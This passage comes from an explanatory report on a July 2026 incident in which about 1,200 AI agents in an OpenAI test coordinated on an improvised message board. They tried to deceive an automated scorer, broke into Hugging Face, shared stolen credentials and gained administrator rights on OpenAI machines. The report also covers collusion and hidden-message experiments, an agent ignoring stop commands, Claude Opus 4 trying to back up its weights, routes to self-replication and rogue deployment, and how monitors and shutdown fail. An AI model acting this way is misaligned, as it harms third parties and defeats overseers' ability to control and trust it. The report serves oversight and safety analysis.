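The company then searched far more widely, scanning 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. A person spending 20 seconds on each transcript would have needed about 25 years of full-time work to review just the flagged ones.

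The wider search is somewhat reassuring. Missing any of the four would have been alarming, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like, so finding them again does not show that the search would find something unfamiliar. Anthropic could learn more by hiding realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search missed. It could also have another developer's model repeat the review, since models trained by different companies are less likely to overlook the same things.

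### Designs that helped in tests

Researchers have found few designs that clearly help people catch more of an agent's mistakes. The most promising design in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was the checklist with the agent's assumptions. However, people took longer with it in the second study, and the full interface built around it did not improve detection. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have made people too confident. Some of the ticks were wrong because they relied on the agent's own account of what it had done.

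Other experiments tested AI systems that give answers instead of taking actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite one in which people relied less on wrong answers when the system expressed uncertainty in words, and another in which people made better decisions when the system explained what would have changed its answer. They also cite a warning that people can misread such explanations. These ideas might well carry over to agents, for instance by having an agent mark the steps it is least sure about, but someone would have to test that.

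Letting people redirect an agent during the task also seems to help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. However, another study they cite found that taking part in the planning did not teach people when to trust the agent. A user who has approved a sensible plan may assume the agent followed it.

A different approach is to choose work that people can check without relying on the agent's own report. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research published up to the end of August and finds that the evidence for agents' growing abilities is stronger than the evidence that anyone can reliably verify what they have done. It points out that a limited coding agent, with automatic tests and a record of every change, may be easier to verify than a more capable agent clicking through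 someone's account. In the pizza order, the log was wrong but the cart was right, so a program that compared the two would have caught the mistake without anyone reading the log.

An outside record would not have shown that the agent estimated a ticket price in the aquarium errand, and only three participants noticed that it had. A line saying that the agent had found no child's price and had used an estimate would have informed all of them, and it would have taken a few seconds to read. One participant in the second study ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent could not find.

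## Does working in a group make agents harder to oversee?

A reviewer who checks agents one at a time can miss what they do together. To understand much of what the group of about 1,200 agents did in July, someone has to compare many of their separate records.

### What a group adds to the risk

The simplest difference between a group and a single agent is that a group makes more attempts. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing some limit, such as by reaching the internet, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents crosses it is about 70%. A developer who tested the agent 100 times beforehand would have about a 90% chance of seeing no crossing.

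If the agents can't communicate, on average only 1.2 of the 1,200 get past the limit. If the first to succeed tells the others how, they can all follow. The chance that at least one gets past the limit is still 70%, but the average number that do rises to about 840.

Sharing also helps agents before any of them has succeeded. Suppose crossing the limit takes three separate discoveries, and an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of making each. A lone agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all three. If 50 agents work separately, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them makes all three. If they pool what they find, each discovery can come from a different agent, and the chance that the group makes all three rises to about 98%.

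Agents can also divide up work that none of them could or would do alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment that combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model with fewer restrictions. Either model alone produced the requested harmful code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave each model the parts of the job that suited it, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. People planned the division of labour in that experiment, whereas in July the agents planned it themselves.

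Copies of one model also tend to share faults, so they don't fail independently. In the extreme case, where either all 1,200 agents cross the limit or none does, the chance of a crossing is 0.1% instead of the 70% for independent agents, but any crossing involves every agent. Real groups must fall between this extreme and full independence.

The agents in the July group shared at least one important mistake. They had found a way to get the answers to their tasks without solving them, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. This belief came from a published paper about the test, and hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to fool the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI's version of the test did not check the records.

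Finally, a group can do harm that an overseer would not see in any single record. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Someone who compared one rewrite with the previous version would typically have seen a loss of about five percentage points, which might have seemed tolerable.

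Agents may not need to exchange messages to coordinate. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and a study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that profit margins then rose by 28% where two stations competed. The algorithms probably learned to avoid undercutting each other. An inspector could read one station's records without finding anything wrong, because the evidence is in how the stations' prices moved together.

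### How the July group organised itself

The group's main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The older agent gave it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others.

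Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on part of the work they received, and 9 of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Other coordinators emerged during the attack on Hugging Face and gave agents particular parts of it. The attack faded after the eleven coordinators that the investigators ranked as most important stopped, but many other agents stopped at the same time, so this doesn't show that the group depended on its leaders.

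The agents developed rules that nobody had planned. They named an owner for a shared job and used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was meant to change it. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, another agent checked how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent.

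These rules didn't always work well. One agent made a riskier proposal, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages to prove who had sent them. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others. The coordinator had long-running agents recruit volunteers from among the agents that had little computing budget left. The experiments could end a volunteer's run or make its task impossible to finish. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but another agent argued that the volunteer's own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer then decided to keep its promise, though it is unclear whether it did. Several other volunteers'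 runs did end early.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many of the volunteers had already concluded that they would fail and had little to lose. One agent that still had something to lose cancelled its own attempt at a kind of experiment it had been the first to propose, because the risk to its task was too high. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents, which may have contributed. The sacrifices can be explained without assuming that the agents felt loyalty to one another.

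### Why agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. This rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because most of the agents in the test never used the board, and many of those that did were already looking for a way to cheat.

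The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or systems that agents could share | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
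| Another agent had assigned the work, or agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To restart the program it was supposed to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If the classifications are roughly right, most of the agents would probably have joined without orders. What they got from the group was mainly the knowledge that there was a way in, and the example of others using it. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

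A few agents held back. One recognised that another agent had uploaded malicious files and decided not to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials.

One agent gained access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected was the same one that had found Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them for everyone, so it apparently did not object to breaking into a company.

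Agents hardly ever considered telling a person what was happening. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, and it found only three to six agents that considered it, none of which told anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. At least one agent raised an alarm, but on the message board, where it called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in a log.

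### What the group could do that a lone agent could not

Wijk and colleagues think the group did several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The clearest example is how the group learned about the scoring. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so a lone agent cannot find out what happens next. Some agents in the group arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended, and later agents used it to plan better experiments.

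The investigators are less sure about the other achievements. They say they would need more experiments to know how difficult some of them were, and that coordination may sometimes have distracted agents instead of helping them. The group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. The investigators also worry that the AI models that did much of their analysis exaggerated how impressive and well organised the group was.

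It is even harder to tell how much teamwork contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found the users' credentials and, the next day, the first way to read files on the company's servers. A different agent was the first to run its own commands there. Hundreds of others were trying at the same time, but a much smaller group might have succeeded if it had happened to include those two. OpenAI could investigate this by running the same number of agents on the same tasks in a strictly isolated environment, with and without a way to communicate with each other, and comparing how far they got.

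### Experiments on collusion

Before the July attack, most of the evidence came from small experiments and simpler systems. Seventeen months earlier, Hammond and colleagues described three ways a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude, which means cooperating when people do not want them to. Hammond and colleagues also discussed groups that develop goals or abilities none of their members has. They knew of no case in which a group of advanced agents had done this in a way that posed an obvious risk, so their warnings were fairly speculative at the time.

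One of their experiments tested whether a model could hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 managed this 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the results don't show how often models would do this on their own. The July agents wrote quite openly to one another, but if the ability to hide messages keeps improving, overseers can't count on being able to read what every future group writes.

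Hammond and colleagues also tested whether a model would manipulate an AI overseer without being told to. They trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, and never when told that people would. The model had learned about manipulation from the documents, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary models would do this, but it suggests that a model may treat an AI overseer differently from a human one.

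Another cited experiment simulated up to a million agents and showed that harmful instructions could spread from one agent to all the others in few rounds of contact. If every affected agent passes the instructions to one new agent in each round, the number of affected agents doubles every round and reaches a million after 20 rounds.

All these experiments used models that are now old, so the July records are probably better evidence about current agents than their percentages are. Researchers have continued to work on the problem. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, examines ways to audit groups of agents for collusion.

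### Agents that check one another

A group can also make oversight easier. Hammond and colleagues note that networks of agents could help detect security threats, and that a group may cope with faults better than a single agent. Misconduct is also more likely to be reported when many agents see it. If 1,200 agents see it and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, there is a 70% chance that at least one will.

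None of the 1,200 agents reported the attack in July. If each had had even a 1 in 400 chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95%. But copies of one model don't act independently, and some of the few agents that considered reporting saw no way to do it. Developers could test whether a better way to report would help by giving every agent a direct channel to a person, having one agent misbehave on purpose, and counting how many of the others report it.

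The veto of the email shows that one agent can restrain another, but it depended on the first agent asking and another with the right scruple answering, which is a poor basis for a safeguard. A developer could instead give one agent the job of checking the others' riskier actions and the power to block them. That agent would have to remain independent of the others. Hammond and colleagues warn that many schemes in which one AI system checks another depend on the two having different objectives, and that collusion would undermine these schemes. They suggest using a variety of models to make shared failures less likely. Two models from the same developer may not be varied enough, since agents running on each of the two OpenAI models involved joined the July attack.

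OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not harmful in itself. It trains its models to split a task among a few helper agents, which exchange information through a tool the company provides. The July agents, by contrast, had separate tasks and used a channel nobody had meant to give them.

Agents that work on a large job together have to communicate, and their messages give overseers something to read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on the July messages to work out what had happened. If the agents had cooperated without messages, as the petrol stations' algorithms did, the investigation would have been much harder.

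Agents may not keep to the channels they are given. OpenAI believes that its models began improvising channels as a result of their training with the official tool. In one training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to use the July message board. The problem is probably not confined to OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. A developer that trains its models to collaborate should therefore expect them to try to collaborate where they are not allowed to, and look for channels it did not provide.

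### What an overseer of a group must be able to see

The investigators could not tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was from a partial set of records. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. These covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and for a while the investigators mistook the coordinator's name for the name of a project phase. Once they had a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could match messages with the agents that wrote and read them, and follow a project from one agent to the next.

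An overseer of a group needs the same kinds of connection, preferably while the agents are still running:

| Event in July | What one agent's record shows | What the overseer also needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posted credentials it had found | The agent sent a message | Which agents read it, and what they did next |
| An agent carried out an assignment | The agent followed an instruction | Where the instruction came from, and whether a person had given it |
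| An agent's run ended during an experiment | A failed task | Whether other agents had asked for the experiment, and what they learned from it |
| Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face | One agent tried a new approach | How many others were doing the same thing |

To see all this, the overseer first has to know which agents can affect one another, including through shared services such as the package server. A chart of which agents are supposed to work together would have shown no links between the July agents.

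Overseers can detect some warning signs without reading the agents' messages. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. An alarm that went off when many agents with unrelated tasks began contacting the same outside company could have caught this, provided it covered the indirect routes they were using. It would also have produced false alarms, because agents often have good reasons to visit the same popular website.

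An overseer who reads the messages after the agents have finished can start with the most influential ones. Wijk and colleagues scored messages by how much they changed the actions of the agents that read them, and found that a small share of the messages accounted for most of the effect. Because they could calculate the scores only afterwards, someone watching a group live would have to guess which messages mattered, perhaps by looking for those that many agents had just read.

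In July, one company ran all the agents and could combine their records. When agents from several companies work together, each company may have records only of its own agents, and may be unwilling to share those records because they contain trade secrets or customers' private information. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers, which could help people trace an action to a particular agent. But an identifier would not give anyone the right to read that agent's messages to the others.

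## Can agents still be stopped once they reach outside machines?

An overseer who can see what a group of agents is doing still needs a way to stop them, and how hard that is depends on where the model runs. An agent can break into a computer on another continent while the model directing it stays in its developer's data centre. Stopping the agent is harder if it has gained authority over some of the developer's own computers, and harder still if a copy of the model's weights is running on machines the developer doesn't own.

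### Three situations

If an agent acts on outside systems but does not run on them, its developer can stop it by ending its run. The owner of an outside system can shut the agent out by revoking credentials or taking a machine offline, but cannot stop it from trying elsewhere. Neither step undoes what the agent has already done. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real business's user data and deleted records, Hindustan Times reports. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

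A developer can still stop agents that have gained control of some of its computers, but it may have to use machines the agents have altered. A monitoring tool may miss activity, or a stop command may pass through a server the agents control. As a last resort, staff or the cloud company that owns the machines can cut the power. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that agents could infiltrate a developer's infrastructure and create an unauthorised deployment on its servers. After stopping the agents, the developer still has to work out which accounts, programs and records it can trust.

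If a copy of an agent's weights is running on outside machines, the developer cannot turn it off. The owners of those machines can, if they know what is running, and banks or police may be able to cut off the money that pays for them. But somebody has to find every copy, because any that is missed can be copied again. If 20 cloud companies each host one copy, and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 12% chance of finding them all. This can happen without theft, because some developers publish their models' weights.

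### Where the July incident belongs

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the July agents rogue but not sovereign. They got into other companies' systems without anyone's approval, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could eventually have found those computers and turned them off. He notes that the agents didn't copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, as they might have if they were trying to survive a shutdown.

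According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell said OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to agents that had broken into Hugging Face and then "came back".

OpenAI's technical report supports Ball's main point, since it describes no copying of weights and the company could end the runs itself. But the full shutdown took ten days from the alert on 19 July. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model and models derived from it until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down a version it had missed. The report does not suggest that anyone had hidden that version. A company that runs many versions of a model on many machines may lose track of some.

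Russell is right that agents gained authority over some of OpenAI's computers. On 19 July they had administrator rights over a cluster of machines, as well as credentials for the services that manage the company's secrets and identities. OpenAI had to start rebuilding the cluster, including its database and storage. But the report doesn't support Russell's claim that the agents took control of "a large part of OpenAI". It doesn't state what share of the company's computers they controlled, and it says the incident did not affect products or customer data. Wijk and colleagues, the independent investigators, can't settle the question because the break-in at OpenAI was outside the scope of their work.

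The agents that broke in on 19 July ran on a different model from the earlier agents, so they were not the same agents coming back. This is more worrying in one way, because material the earlier agents left behind had kept a way in open after their runs ended.

### From detection to repair

Stopping an agent takes a series of steps, and in July different companies took them at different times:

| Step | What happened in July | What it left undone |
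|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's alert came on 19 July | Neither company knew the two were connected |
| Attribute | The companies linked their investigations on 20 July | Agents could have continued until then |
| Decide | OpenAI's responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert | Other versions of the model were still running |
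| Revoke credentials | Hugging Face replaced its own; OpenAI removed the agents' accounts | Copied data stayed copied |
| Cut the network | OpenAI blocked the research environment's outbound traffic on 20 July | Files and programs remained on outside machines |
| Halt the computers | OpenAI shut down the main model's family between 19 and 29 July | Anything the agents had left for others to find |
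| Notify outsiders | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Other victims still had to check their own systems |
| Repair | Both companies rebuilt machines | Nobody could make stolen secrets secret again |

The longest delay was the eleven and a half days between the agents getting back online and the alert, before OpenAI had any decision to make. Hugging Face had meanwhile dealt with the breach of its own systems alone. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had closed the flaws the agents first used, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but still didn't know which model was responsible.

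Attribution was slow because each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI could have identified the agents as its own, but did not know that they had attacked anyone. The companies made the connection only by comparing the stolen credentials each had found. The delay did little extra harm at Hugging Face, because the attack had faded by 13 July. But if an attack is still under way, the victim can only defend its own systems until it knows whom to contact.

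Ball wants agents to carry permanent identifiers that lead back to a responsible person. This would help with agents whose operators cooperate, but an agent evading control has a reason to drop its identifier. The proposal would work better if cloud companies and banks refused to deal with unidentified agents.

A quicker decision after the alert on 19 July could have limited what the agents accessed. Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert and gained full control of an underlying machine an hour and a quarter later. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later, staff might have stopped the agents two hours before they read the secrets. An administrator account that an agent created that afternoon remained in place for more than seven hours after the shutdown began. OpenAI is now building tools to halt all evaluations of a given kind at once, and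 deciding who may order a pause, a notification or a restart.

A model can also be stopped without being destroyed. According to a reporter's notes quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model. OpenAI's report describes moving the weights to restricted storage, so unless the company has since deleted them, "permanently" is a promise not to run the model again.

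### Permissions that lapse

Detection matters less if agents stop by default. An operator could let an agent run for a fixed period, such as a day, after which it stops unless a person renews its permission. This resembles a dead man's switch, the handle or pedal that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. The automatic shutdown OpenAI is building works only after an alert, so it would have done nothing between 8 and 19 July.

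Suppose agents start misbehaving at a random time, and the person who renews their permission each day has a one in four chance of noticing each time. The agents would continue for three and a half days on average, 12 hours until the first renewal and three days after it. With hourly renewals and the same chance, the average is three and a half hours. But if 1,000 agents each need their own renewal, someone has to make 24,000 decisions a day and will probably check each one less carefully. If the chance of noticing fell to about 1 in 85, hourly renewals would stop the agents no sooner than daily ones.

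A dead man's pedal failed in 2003 when a train driver near Sydney died of a heart attack and his slumped body held the pedal down, leading to a fatal crash. Many trains now also require drivers to respond to a regular signal. A similar failure could occur with agents if someone renews their permission without checking anything. Requiring that person to say which outside systems the agents have contacted since the last renewal would help, but only if that person is willing to refuse. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, knew a good deal on 27 June and would probably still have renewed permission.

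People also defeat such switches for convenience. Boat drivers are supposed to wear a cord that cuts the engine if they fall overboard, but some tie it to the boat. An operator might similarly write a program that renews every permission at midnight. Agents might also obtain lasting access for themselves. On 9 July, some obtained access tokens for OpenAI's package server that were valid for a year.

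Stopping by default can cause harm too, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. Many spacecraft enter a safe mode and try to restore contact when they have received no signal from the ground for too long. An agent could complete or reverse its current step and then wait. An attacker might still shut down the agents defending a network by preventing the overseer from answering. A lapsed permission also has no effect on a copy running on a machine whose owner ignores the lapse.

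### Why a stop button may not be enough

Some stop commands fail because they rely on the agent to obey them. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, March 2026) describes an AI safety director at Meta whose agent deleted her emails in bulk and ignored repeated commands to stop. Ending the program that runs an agent doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Restoring a backup can bring back deleted records, but it can't retrieve copies that agents have taken, and a backup made after agents got in may preserve whatever they left behind. If an agent has sent money or traded shares, the other party may refuse to reverse the transaction. Russell has warned that a loss of control could easily occur in financial markets.

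Legal duties to provide a stop button usually fall on whoever supplies or uses the agent. In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance under which financial institutions would keep the ability to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch, Hindustan Times reports. This would help a bank with its own agents, but not with an agent that someone else had set loose on its systems, which is the situation Hugging Face faced in July.

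Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models does not discuss emergency stops at the level of the model. A company that uses an agent might be able to stop its own copy while the same model kept running for thousands of other customers. If the fault lay in the model, only its developer could stop every copy, and only if the weights had not left the developer's computers.

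Stopping an agent also does not settle who is responsible for what it did. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. One difference is that Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the offence requires intentional access. The worm is a closer precedent for the problem of stopping copies that run on other machines. When Morris saw that it was spreading out of control, a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

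### Could a model copy itself elsewhere?

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on individual tasks they would have to complete to replicate themselves, such as obtaining computing power. Success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute cautioned that these were controlled, simplified tests and that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

A simple calculation helps explain the gap. If replication takes five steps, and a model has an independent 60% chance of completing each, it completes all five about 8% of the time. But 50 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. This estimate would be too high if the model can never complete one of the steps, since more attempts won't help, and could be too low if agents share what they learn.

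Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back up its own weights when testers led it to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it, according to Platformer. This was a controlled test with an unusual threat, so it shows that such attempts are possible but not that they are common.

The July incident is newer evidence of some of the skills involved. Agents obtained credentials for cloud services, ran programs on other companies' machines and moved a private 731-megabyte file. The weights of a leading model would probably be hundreds of times larger, so a developer would have a better chance of noticing a transfer. OpenAI's security plan includes alarms for unusual traffic volumes.

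A copy also needs specialised computers, which somebody has to pay for. Ball considers this the only built-in limit on how far agents could spread. If suitable machines cost $20 an hour to rent, a single copy would have to earn or steal about $14,600 a month. He expects some agents to do freelance work and others to commit crimes. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent reported in December 2025 that it had attempted to mine cryptocurrency, a small sign of agents seeking money without permission. They did not report that it was trying to pay for a copy of itself.

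Ball thinks agents that support themselves are inevitable, partly because the abilities they need are also commercially useful. He has met people who say they intend to release such agents. He would freeze the assets of agents that break the law rather than ban all self-supporting agents, because he thinks a complete ban would push even harmless ones towards crime. Given his argument, agents will probably become able to survive on their own, but how many do so will depend on how well developers guard model weights and how carefully cloud companies check their customers.

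### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators of the July incident, is more concerned about agents that stay on their developer's computers. At the end of August 2026, writing in a personal capacity, she forecast that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning a group of agents that keeps running on the company's computers without the company's knowledge.

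Her main reason is how quickly the behaviour changed. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved one agent altering a test or looking up an answer. In July, more than 1,000 agents cooperated for days on ways to deceive the scorer. She expects agents' abilities to keep improving very fast, and she thinks another jump of that size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try hard to maintain a hidden deployment. That deployment could then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company, and later of governments that depended on its systems. Platformer quotes her as saying that the incident "feels like" it is more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

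The six months apply only to agents' ability to take the first step. She did not predict a takeover by February 2027, although some readers understood her that way.

One reply is that companies could run dangerous tests on machines with no outside connections. This would make an escape from a test much less likely, but it doesn't help with agents that write a company's own software, because they need access to its systems. Another reply is that the July agents were just trying to complete their tasks, so they had no reason to keep running afterwards. This has some support, since OpenAI's report describes no attempt by agents to prolong their runs or start new copies of a model, and most of the attack ended when the runs did.

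Cotra's forecast is more convincing about concealment than about persistence. The July agents went unnoticed while making little effort to hide from people, and later ones obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. But a lasting deployment would also need computing power after its original runs ended, and nobody has shown that current agents can obtain that undetected. The material left on the package server gave later agents a way back in, but OpenAI itself had started their runs.

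A developer could test the forecast in a sealed copy of its own systems by having agents try to keep an unauthorised deployment running and measuring how long staff took to find it. Letting outsiders see the results would help, because Cotra also worries that AI companies could hide such problems instead of fixing them.

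## Who checks the developers' own oversight?

Many of the most capable agents run only inside the companies that build them. Outsiders will usually learn of a rogue deployment on such a company's computers, or of a careless test, only if the company looks for the problem and then tells them.

### The case for leaving it to the company

Developers know their own systems far better than outsiders do. In July the outside investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request each set of data. OpenAI's staff explained how they had put the data together, and one of them helped check 18.8 million stored entries for hidden messages. Without that help, the investigators could easily have misread the evidence.

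A company can also act faster than outside reviewers. Wijk and colleagues reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Even a permanent outside team would probably have to ask the company to stop a run, since the team would have no authority over the machines.

Security is another concern, because anyone who gains access to unreleased models becomes a target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed two incidents: attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

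These are good reasons to screen outsiders and have them work on the company's premises and devices, but weaker reasons to exclude them, because a company can know its systems very well and still have an interest in not acting on what it knows.

### Why a company may not act on what it knows

An honest company can still make the wrong decision when others bear part of the damage. Suppose stopping a test would cost a developer $1 million, and continuing carries a 5% chance of an attack that does $30 million of damage. The expected damage is $1.5 million, so stopping is better. But if $20 million of the damage would fall on other companies, the developer's own expected loss is only $500,000, and it can expect to save money by continuing.

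A company has a similar reason to keep quiet afterwards. OpenAI's leaders had known about the agents' posts on the German wiki for weeks before outside researchers exposed them, and had kept the case hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

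The researchers could expose this case because the evidence was on a website OpenAI didn't run. SiliconANGLE reports that they rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for the message boards on its package server.

OpenAI itself argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside checks help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June is an example of such a blind spot. An outsider might have made the same mistake, but would not have had a test schedule to keep.

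### The July investigation as a model

No law appears to have required OpenAI to let the three investigators in. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice after their drafts described gaps in the data. On the last visit, it provided transcripts for nearly all the agents on the main message board. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

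The investigators took no fee, although they accepted free computing credits. METR can afford this because it has other funding. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

The scope was the weakest part of the arrangement. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed. The answer was that it had, which supports OpenAI's defence that the circumstances were unusual.

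The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the redactions should worry them, and it reveals no secrets.

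Wijk and colleagues also admit to a pressure that a redaction clause would not reveal. They knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is hardly flattering to OpenAI. But investigators who need a company's permission to return will always have some reason to soften their criticism.

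### What a fuller investigation would need

METR published a more ambitious proposal on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every serious case of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would establish what happened, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address those causes.

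| What METR proposes | What the July investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
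| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on whether the remedy will work | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of what the model would do in a similar situation. METR also suggests retraining models without particular parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could be very expensive for a leading model, so investigators would probably have to try it on smaller ones.

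METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and says a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The July investigation did this well, but the harder half of METR's proposal, which covers causes and remedies, still needs to be done.

METR already had evidence that such cases were common. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of private information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or gained privileges they should not have had, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. We can't infer a rate from these incidents, because the total depends partly on what the companies shared, but they are evidence against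 treating what happened in July as a freak event.

### The four embedded assessments

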